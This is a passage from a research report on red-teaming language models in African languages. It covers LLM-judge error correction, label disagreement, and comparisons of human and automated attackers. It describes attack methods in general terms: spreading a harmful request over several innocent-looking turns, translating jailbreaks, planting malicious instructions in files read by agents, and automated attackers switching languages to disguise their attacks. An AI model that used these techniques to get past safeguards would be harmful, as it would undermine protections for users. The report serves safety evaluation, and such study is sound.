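The true attack success rate is 10%, but the measured rate is 21.5%. Most of the responses the judge labels harmful are false alarms, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one and the judge mislabels some of them.

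If the two error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.215 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.065 ÷ 0.65 = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. The example's judge overstates true rates below about 43% and understates those above it. A judge that often mistakes harmful responses for refusals, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done, starts to understate the true rate at a much lower point.

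Judge error can also make two languages appear to differ when their true rates are the same. If the same judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in Swahili, it would measure a true rate of 10% as 13.5%. With the weaker figures in Amharic, it would measure that rate as 21.5%. A reader would wrongly conclude from the eight-point gap that the model was less safe in Amharic.

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need people to label some of the same responses, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate. If people label 200 randomly chosen responses, the corrected 10% in the example would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The human labels alone would give a margin of about four points, so they are better used without the judge when the judge is this weak and the rate this low. Lee and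 colleagues identify conditions in which adding the judge does help, mainly when it is more accurate.

Researchers also can't safely measure a judge's errors on one model and apply the correction to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same correction for two models can reverse which one looks better. The same problem could easily arise in TukaBench, where GPT-4.1's labels in Igbo matched people's on 72% of GPT-5.2's responses but only 45% of GPT-4o's.

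### Contests that filter with LLM judges

In Zindi's contest, LLM judges decided which attacks entered the benchmark, so their errors affect its contents as well as any score. If the judge described above receives 1,000 attacks and 500 of them worked, it keeps 475, of which 16% did not work. If only 100 worked, it keeps 215, of which 63% did not work. The quality of the benchmark therefore depends on how many of the attacks sent to the judges worked, and the organisers have not published that number.

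The judge also discards a fifth of the genuine attacks. The losses would probably be heaviest in the languages it handles least accurately, which would further reduce small languages' share of the benchmark.

The contest's rubric also included the accuracy of the attacker's category labels. Models chose poorly among AfriGuard's ten categories, so they may not be reliable at checking labels drawn from the contest's 16 risk categories and 39 attack techniques, although checking a proposed label is easier than choosing one.

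The organisers had good reasons to use LLM judges. At TukaBench's price of $0.20 per label, having three people label each of the 42,329 submitted attacks would have cost about $25,000, five times the prize money. The organisers also used more than one judge, had Claude Sonnet settle disagreements, and reran the attacks on the target models, as meganomaly explains.

A panel of judges helps more when its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten LLM judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors overlapped even more among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective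 Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

A tie-breaker doesn't solve this, because it only labels the cases where the first two judges disagree. If Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5 give a Wolof response the same wrong label, the response never goes to Claude Sonnet for correction.

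If LLM judges also graded the rerun attacks, the second grading could have removed some of their false alarms. If its errors were unrelated to those in the first grading, only about 20 of the 135 false alarms in the example would remain. But a model tends to respond similarly to the same prompt, and a judge that wrongly flagged the first response may well flag the second, so many more than 20 could remain.

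Having people check 500 attacks would settle much of the uncertainty. Three labels per attack would cost about $300 in total at TukaBench's rate, although contest entries may take longer to read. The sample should include attacks that the judges rejected, because checking only the benchmark would uncover false alarms but miss genuine attacks that the judges threw out. A sample of 500 would be too small to estimate separate error rates for all 18 languages, so the organisers might start with the four that dominate the benchmark.

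### When disagreement is not an error

So far, the label chosen by most human labellers has counted as correct. This works when labellers disagree because someone made a mistake or misread the response, but less well when they understood the response and disagree about whether it is harmful.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with 123 safety ratings each. Alpha measures agreement between raters and corrects for chance, much as kappa does. AfriGuard's average alpha was 0.985 for safe and unsafe prompts. The difference is probably due to DICES containing many borderline conversations and AfriGuard almost none, since African labellers are unlikely to agree that much more about harm.

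Researchers disagree about what drives the differences in DICES. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites it as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict safety ratings, but *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* found only a weak demographic signal. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points to earlier work in which people's moral values and personal rating habits predicted their labels better than broad demographic groups did. It also found that culture mattered even in safety datasets not designed to bring out cultural differences. A project that recruits one labeller from each ethnic group may therefore miss much of the disagreement.

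These differences also persist among experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that mental health experts disagreed about AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. An average of their scores would match none of those philosophies.

It helps to decide in advance whether labellers should apply one shared rule or give their own judgement. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, calls the first kind of guideline *prescriptive* and the second *descriptive*. A single final label suits prescriptive guidelines but loses information when the guidelines are descriptive. Most of the datasets in the survey combined the labels anyway, 48 of them by simple majority, and nine discarded the items on which people disagreed.

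Red-teaming needs shared rules for some labels and room for disagreement on others. Whether a response contains working instructions for a fraud is mostly a question of fact, so it makes sense to use a shared rule and adjudicate disagreements. Whether a joke about Igbo traders is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, and Igbo and Yoruba readers may reasonably differ. AfriGuard's guidelines treat requests for help with illegal activity as unsafe, but where the law punishes same-sex relationships, two careful labellers could disagree about an ordinary request for same-sex dating advice.

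TukaBench's Amharic responses seem to show a different kind of disagreement. The three labellers each chose a different label for 36 of the 250 responses (14%), compared with 4 of 250 in Igbo. Akinode and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous model output, so the labellers may have agreed about what counts as harmful but not about what the responses meant. The comparison with the LLM judges left out these ties, which makes the judges' task somewhat easier.

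Researchers can partly separate error from real disagreement by giving labellers some of the same items again a few weeks later. Labellers who change their answer were probably careless or unsure, while those who repeat it and can explain it probably hold a different view. Asking labellers first whether they understood the response would identify cases like the Amharic one. In AfriGuard, labellers with low agreement reviewed their work until their agreement rose. This can correct slips, but it may also push people with a minority view to give it up.

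Publishing every labeller's answer alongside the majority label would let others see where labellers disagreed. For the joke about Igbo traders, a developer would learn more from seeing a two-to-one split than from the label "harmful". Two or three labellers per language are too few to show whether such a split follows ethnic, religious or generational lines. A study of contested harms would need many more labellers, but it could ask them about far fewer prompts.

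## Crowds compared with experts and automated attacks

Testing whether a model will help with mobile-money fraud in Swahili requires writing as Swahili speakers do, knowing how the fraud works in Kenya, and knowing how to get a model past a refusal. Few people have all three skills, and each way of organising a red team tends to supply only one or two.

| Method | Language | Subject of the harm | Attacking models |
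|---|---|---|---|
| Zindi's contest | Probably, since participants chose their languages | By chance | Some, mostly known techniques |
| Amplify's professionals | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Marx and Dunaiski's native speakers | Yes | Not required | Borrowed from earlier testers' conversations |
| Government institutes' joint tests | Yes, for translating and grading | Mostly not local | Borrowed from existing test sets |
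| Automated attackers | Often untested outside English | From training data | Yes |

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "expert" for people with domain knowledge or lived experience, so a chemist and a Hausa-speaking trader could both qualify. A claim that experts beat crowds therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of expertise they had.

### Scripted attacks and live conversations

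Marx and Dunaiski compared machine-translated attacks with attacks by native speakers in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using English as a baseline. They tested seven models that were old by the time the study came out in May 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3-mini.

Marx and Dunaiski used single prompts from MultiJail and conversations from MHJ, a set of 537 conversations in which earlier human testers had spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They translated both into the four languages and back into English with Google Translate, and kept the 47 single prompts and 55 conversations that stayed closest to the original. Because of this selection, their automated tests reflect machine translation at its best.

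The single prompts mostly failed to draw harmful responses. DeepSeek did worst, responding harmfully to 17.4% of them in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023. That figure can't be for plain prompts, because GPT-3.5's average on those across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 14.92%, and 83.49% in Swahili would have made the average at least 27.8%. It probably comes from the test that added a jailbreak instruction, in which case the improvement since 2023 is smaller than the comparison implies.

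Conversations elicited harmful responses far more often. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in one, first when software sent the translated messages in a fixed order and then when people conducted the conversations themselves.

| Language | Scripted | Live testers | Gain in points | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.0% | 15.3 | 79% to 94% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 87% to 91% |
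| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | One tester |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 29% to 79% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 37% to 74% |
| Reported average | 59.8% | 75.8% | 16.0 | |

The reported average for live testers seems to give more weight to languages with more conversations. The unweighted average across the five languages is 72.1%, which makes the gain about 12 points.

The comparison between single prompts and conversations is also uneven, because MHJ contains only conversations that had already worked on some model, while MultiJail's prompts were not selected this way. Still, other research also suggests that conversations are more effective. Anyanwu and colleagues cite Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found models about 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one in English, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the conversation was also in another language. Most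 of the African-language tests described so far, including TukaBench, used single prompts, so they probably understate what an attacker could do over several turns.

### Does better translation explain the gain?

Marx and Dunaiski's live testers corrected Google's translation of the opening message, and success rates rose. The paper concludes that translation quality is the critical factor. But the English success rate rose by 15 points, more than the rate in Zulu or Xhosa, even though the English testers had nothing to translate.

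Live testers made their largest gains over the scripted attacks in Afrikaans, where the translations were best. If poor translation had been holding the scripted attacks back, the largest gains should have come in Xhosa and Zulu, where the translations were worst. Afrikaans and English also had less room to improve, yet live testers closed 65% of the gap to a perfect success rate in Afrikaans and 56% in English, compared with about a quarter in Zulu and Xhosa.

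The live testers had several other advantages over the script:

- **Adapting.** They could react to what the model had just written, for up to ten messages. They also had the first five messages of the original English conversation as a guide.
- **Grading.** They decided for themselves when a response was harmful, and stopped there. The researchers graded the scripted conversations, working from translations back into English.
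- **Models.** They attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The scripted average also includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally the hardest model to break, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the easiest, so it's hard to know which way this biases the comparison.

Marx and Dunaiski also found a strong correlation (0.87 to 0.92) between translation scores and attack success. Across these four languages, though, the ones with less text on the web also have worse translations. A model trained on little Xhosa may fail to give harmful help in it even when the translation is good.

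Translation probably matters. Scripted attacks in Zulu and Xhosa drew more irrelevant and garbled responses, and if adapting helps less in those languages, corrected wording may account for some of the gain there. A small extra experiment could settle this. Native speakers would correct every message in the 55 conversations, and software would send the corrected messages to the same models in the same fixed order. Any gain over the machine-translated script would be due to translation, while any further gain with live testers would have another cause.

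### How much testers differ

One Zulu tester succeeded in 29% of conversations, another in 79%, and the third, judging by the average, in about 77%. The lowest rate is 20 points below Google Translate's and the highest is 30 points above it, so if the study had employed only one of these native speakers, its result would have depended on which one.

The lowest and highest rates are consistent with 7 successes in 24 conversations and 26 in 33. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Differing skill is the obvious explanation, but the testers may also have worked from different conversations. Each tester also graded their own conversations, so one may have been stricter about what counted as harmful.

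With three testers who differ this much, the average has a standard error of about 16 points in Zulu and 11 in Xhosa, which is roughly how far it would typically move with three different testers. Both gains are about 12 points, so neither is secure. The gains in English and Afrikaans do look secure, but they support the argument about translation least. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 15 testers in Xhosa and 32 in Zulu. The Swahili result comes from one tester and could easily have been very different.

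This matters less to a team that only wants to find failures, because one talented tester can find plenty, and a contest with hundreds of entrants is a good way to come across such people. A team that wants to report a failure rate needs many testers and should publish each tester's results along with the average.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Direct comparisons of crowds and experts are rare even in English. Anthropic's staff informally attacked the same models as its American crowdworkers and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues also noted that nobody in the crowd had asked for harmful computer code, and suggested that domain experts might have. The crowd clearly missed some attacks, but the staff may have too, and the two groups had different tasks and different amounts of time.

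Singapore's challenge allows a rough comparison of experts and crowds, although IMDA did not design it as one. Annotators accepted 60% of the responses flagged as harmful by the in-person participants, who were mostly experts in language and culture, and 61% of those flagged in the much larger online round. The online participants seem to have judged harm about as well as the in-person group. The in-person group produced about four times as many accepted failures per person (25 compared with 6), which could reflect greater skill or more time spent on the task.

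For image generators, Rastogi and colleagues compared their trained students in Africa and India with an earlier online crowd, an estimated 57% of whom were from North America. Both groups used the same interface, but only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. The students covered a wider range of cultural subjects, with more about food, ritual and local places. But only 58% of their prompts mentioned anything specific to a culture, compared with 74% of the online crowd's. Much of the online crowd's distinctive material came from one participant, which is a risk in any open contest. The students had local knowledge, training and daily supervision, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

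*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) better isolates skill at attacking. It compares attacks that software assembled at random from known components with attacks assembled with expert guidance. Expert guidance raised the success rate on every susceptible model, generally most where random attacks already did well. Across ten pairings of a model with a type of harm, the two methods' success rates correlated at 0.95, and the paper concludes that the experts amplified known weaknesses and did not find new ones. But two methods can have similar success rates on a type of harm, such as fraud, while succeeding with quite different requests. The experts also had little room to invent anything if they worked from the same components as the software.

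Automated attackers can now write more effective attacks than people. For *GPT-Red* (2026), researchers took test scenarios in which human red-teamers had written the attacks and had a specially trained model replace those attacks with its own. The new attacks succeeded substantially more often. *GPT-Red* acknowledges in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model does not consider. People had already chosen the scenarios in this test, so it did not measure whether the model could find them. This is a large exception for African languages, because someone had to know the Chichewa rumour about albinism, for example, before anyone could test a model on it.

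Automated attacks can also be repetitive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and 3.7% drew offensive replies. Training the attacking model with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". Human-written questions were more often offensive themselves, which suggests that human and automated attacks find different failures.

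Few of these systems have a track record in African languages. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that its developers did not train or evaluate specifically for languages other than English, though it sometimes switched languages to disguise its attacks. Anyanwu and colleagues argue that automated methods lack the idiom and cultural knowledge to write realistic prompts in low-resource languages, but they also argue that qualified human red-teamers for Yoruba and Pidgin are scarce.

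Automated attacks may improve further relative to human ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that an attacking model's success depends on its capability relative to its target, as measured by general benchmarks, and predicts that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. Those benchmarks don't measure how well an attacker writes Wolof. A native speaker may keep an advantage in Wolof long after human red-teamers lose theirs in English, though nobody seems to have tested this.

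### Government tests in Swahili

An international network of government AI institutes has included Swahili in two joint tests. In the test Vij and colleagues describe, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, all from existing test sets. In some categories of harm, the two models tested differed by as much as 31 percentage points in how often they gave acceptable responses in Swahili. The Kenyan graders contributed their knowledge of the language but did not devise attacks of their own.

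They contributed more to the next exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents, which are models that can use software tools such as email or payment systems. The tools were simulated, and each of the nine languages had 156 tasks covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, so its knowledge of local scams became part of the test in every language.

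The two models, which the institutes did not name, passed 35% of the tasks in Swahili and about 40% in English. The gap is small overall but varies widely between types of task. The English figures below are averages calculated from a breakdown by Japan's institute.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Pass rate, English | Pass rate, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 41% | 23% |
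| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | 38 | 37% | 55% |
| The user's request is harmless but easy to carry out unsafely | 25 | 48% | 50% |

Agents could pass a harmful task only by refusing outright, which they did a little over half as often in Swahili. They seem to have done better in Swahili when the danger was hidden in a document. They could also pass those tasks by ignoring the malicious instruction, so poor comprehension may have helped them, much as it lowers attack success rates in chatbots. On the tasks with harmless requests, agents could also fail because they couldn't use the tools, so a low pass rate there is not necessarily a safety problem.

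The gap between English and Swahili on openly harmful requests is wide enough to take seriously, even though different people graded the two languages, each model attempted each task once, and the two LLM judges disagreed with the Kenyan graders on about 40% of tasks. Model A's pass rate on these requests was about 49% in English and 33% in Swahili, and Model B's was 33% in English and 13% in Swahili.

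### A matched comparison

No published study seems to have given a crowd, a group of experts and an automated attacker the same task in an African language. A good one would vary one kind of expertise at a time:

| Group | Language | Subject | Attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | Yes | No | No |
| Native speakers after a two-day course in attacking models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Native-speaking nurses or bank staff after the same course | Yes | Yes | Yes |
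| Experienced red-teamers using machine translation | No | No | Yes |
| An automated attacker | To be measured | To be measured | Yes |

The researchers could randomly assign ordinary native speakers to take the course or not, then compare the two groups to measure what skill at attacking models adds. Comparing the trained native speakers with the nurses would show the value of subject knowledge. Comparisons with the experienced red-teamers would be rougher, because they would differ from the other groups in more than language.

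Every tester would make 20 attempts on the same current models. In half of them, everyone would pursue the same goals, so that success rates could be compared fairly. In the other half, testers would choose their own goals, because finding harms nobody else thought of may be the crowd's main strength. For that half, the useful measures are the number of distinct model failures and how many of them no other group found. Software would log every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. Independent native speakers would grade the responses without knowing which group had produced them, which Marx and Dunaiski's design did not allow.

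*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* has a checklist for human evaluators that covers language competence, domain expertise, pay and conflicts of interest. The checklist would also suit the testers.

With 25 people in each of the four human groups and 500 automated attempts, the study would produce 2,500 responses to grade. Labeling each response three times would cost $1,500 in total at TukaBench's rate. Paying testers what Google's image project paid on average would add $12,000 to $15,000 per language, and professionals would probably want more. If testers differ as much as they did in Zulu and Xhosa, a study of this size would reliably detect differences between groups only if they were at least about 15 to 22 points. It could show that one method is far better than another, but it could not rank methods that are close.

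### Pay, welfare and release

Zindi's $5,000 in prizes comes to $1.19 for each of the 4,216 tests in the benchmark, or 12 cents for each attack submitted. Only five places won money and teams had at most four members, so at least 300 of the 320 participants received nothing. If all 320 spent an average of ten hours each (a hypothetical figure), the prizes came to $1.56 an hour.

Paid work isn't necessarily much more expensive. TukaBench paid $1.10 for a native speaker's correction of a translated prompt and three human labels on a response, not including the cost of writing the prompt. Google's image project budgeted between $5 and $6.50 a prompt at full recruitment, including training and supervision. None of these figures includes the organisers' time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that organisations usually disclose the cost of crowdsourced teams but not of expert or automated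 ones, so nobody can say with confidence which is cheapest.

Prizes are a fair way to reward a hobby, but a less fair way to reward work that produces a reusable dataset. Zindi could have paid $1 for each of the 4,216 tests that entered the benchmark and spent less than the prize fund. This would have rewarded all 307 contributors whose work GSMA counts in the benchmark, though the organisers would have needed to guard against people flooding the contest with easy attacks.

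Organizers also need to consider credit and ownership. Zindi's rules require the top three entrants to assign the copyright in their winning work to Zindi. Amplify credited its contributors by name, but people who write ethnic abuse for a test should probably be able to use a pseudonym.

Organisers also have some responsibility for people who spend weeks trying to produce disturbing material. Google's project recruited adults, warned them about distressing content and let them leave at any time without penalty. Zindi's contest page describes the contest as "Open to all" and has no content warning or mention of counselling. Organisers of an open contest can't supervise everyone, but they can easily let people avoid categories such as sexual violence, and they can publish a contact for support. Automated attacks spare people from writing the prompts, but someone still has to read the responses.

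Releasing the results is also risky. Rastogi and colleagues publish their prompts and labels but review each request for access to the images. This works for image generators because the prompts mostly look harmless and the harmful content is in the images. With a language model, however, the prompt itself is the working attack. Zindi's open licence would let anyone share the contest's attacks, and the English translations make them easy to try elsewhere.

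The danger of publishing an attack depends on the target model. An attack on InkubaLM reveals little, since its developers describe no safeguards to get past. For a chat model such as N-ATLaS, the organisers could tell the developers first, give them a few months to respond, then publish the labels and milder prompts and share the strongest attacks with researchers on request. Even a quick fix would not protect people using already-downloaded copies of the old model.

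### Harms that arise in use

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) objects to the focus on testing models. She argues that many harms in Africa come from how institutions deploy AI, not from what a model can do. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every safety test in one country and still do damage in another with weaker courts and regulators.

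She is right that red-teaming can't find most of this. No prompt will reveal whether a market trader who was refused a loan has anyone to complain to, but an audit of the lender or the records of a local legal-aid group might.

But some of Orembo's examples are failures that a native speaker could catch before release. One is a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. Another, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is software that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo focuses mainly on testing for dangers such as bioweapons and deception. She wants safety benchmarks to include African languages and a regional institute, perhaps under the African Union, to test imported systems. The institute would need people who can write prompts in Hausa and judge the answers.

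Her objection applies more strongly to what organisers have asked crowds to attack. Zindi's participants tested models in isolation, not as part of a bank's or hospital's service, and mostly played a malicious user. Organisers could ask a bank for permission to test the Swahili assistant its customers use, and have some testers play an ordinary customer who words a question badly or misunderstands the reply.
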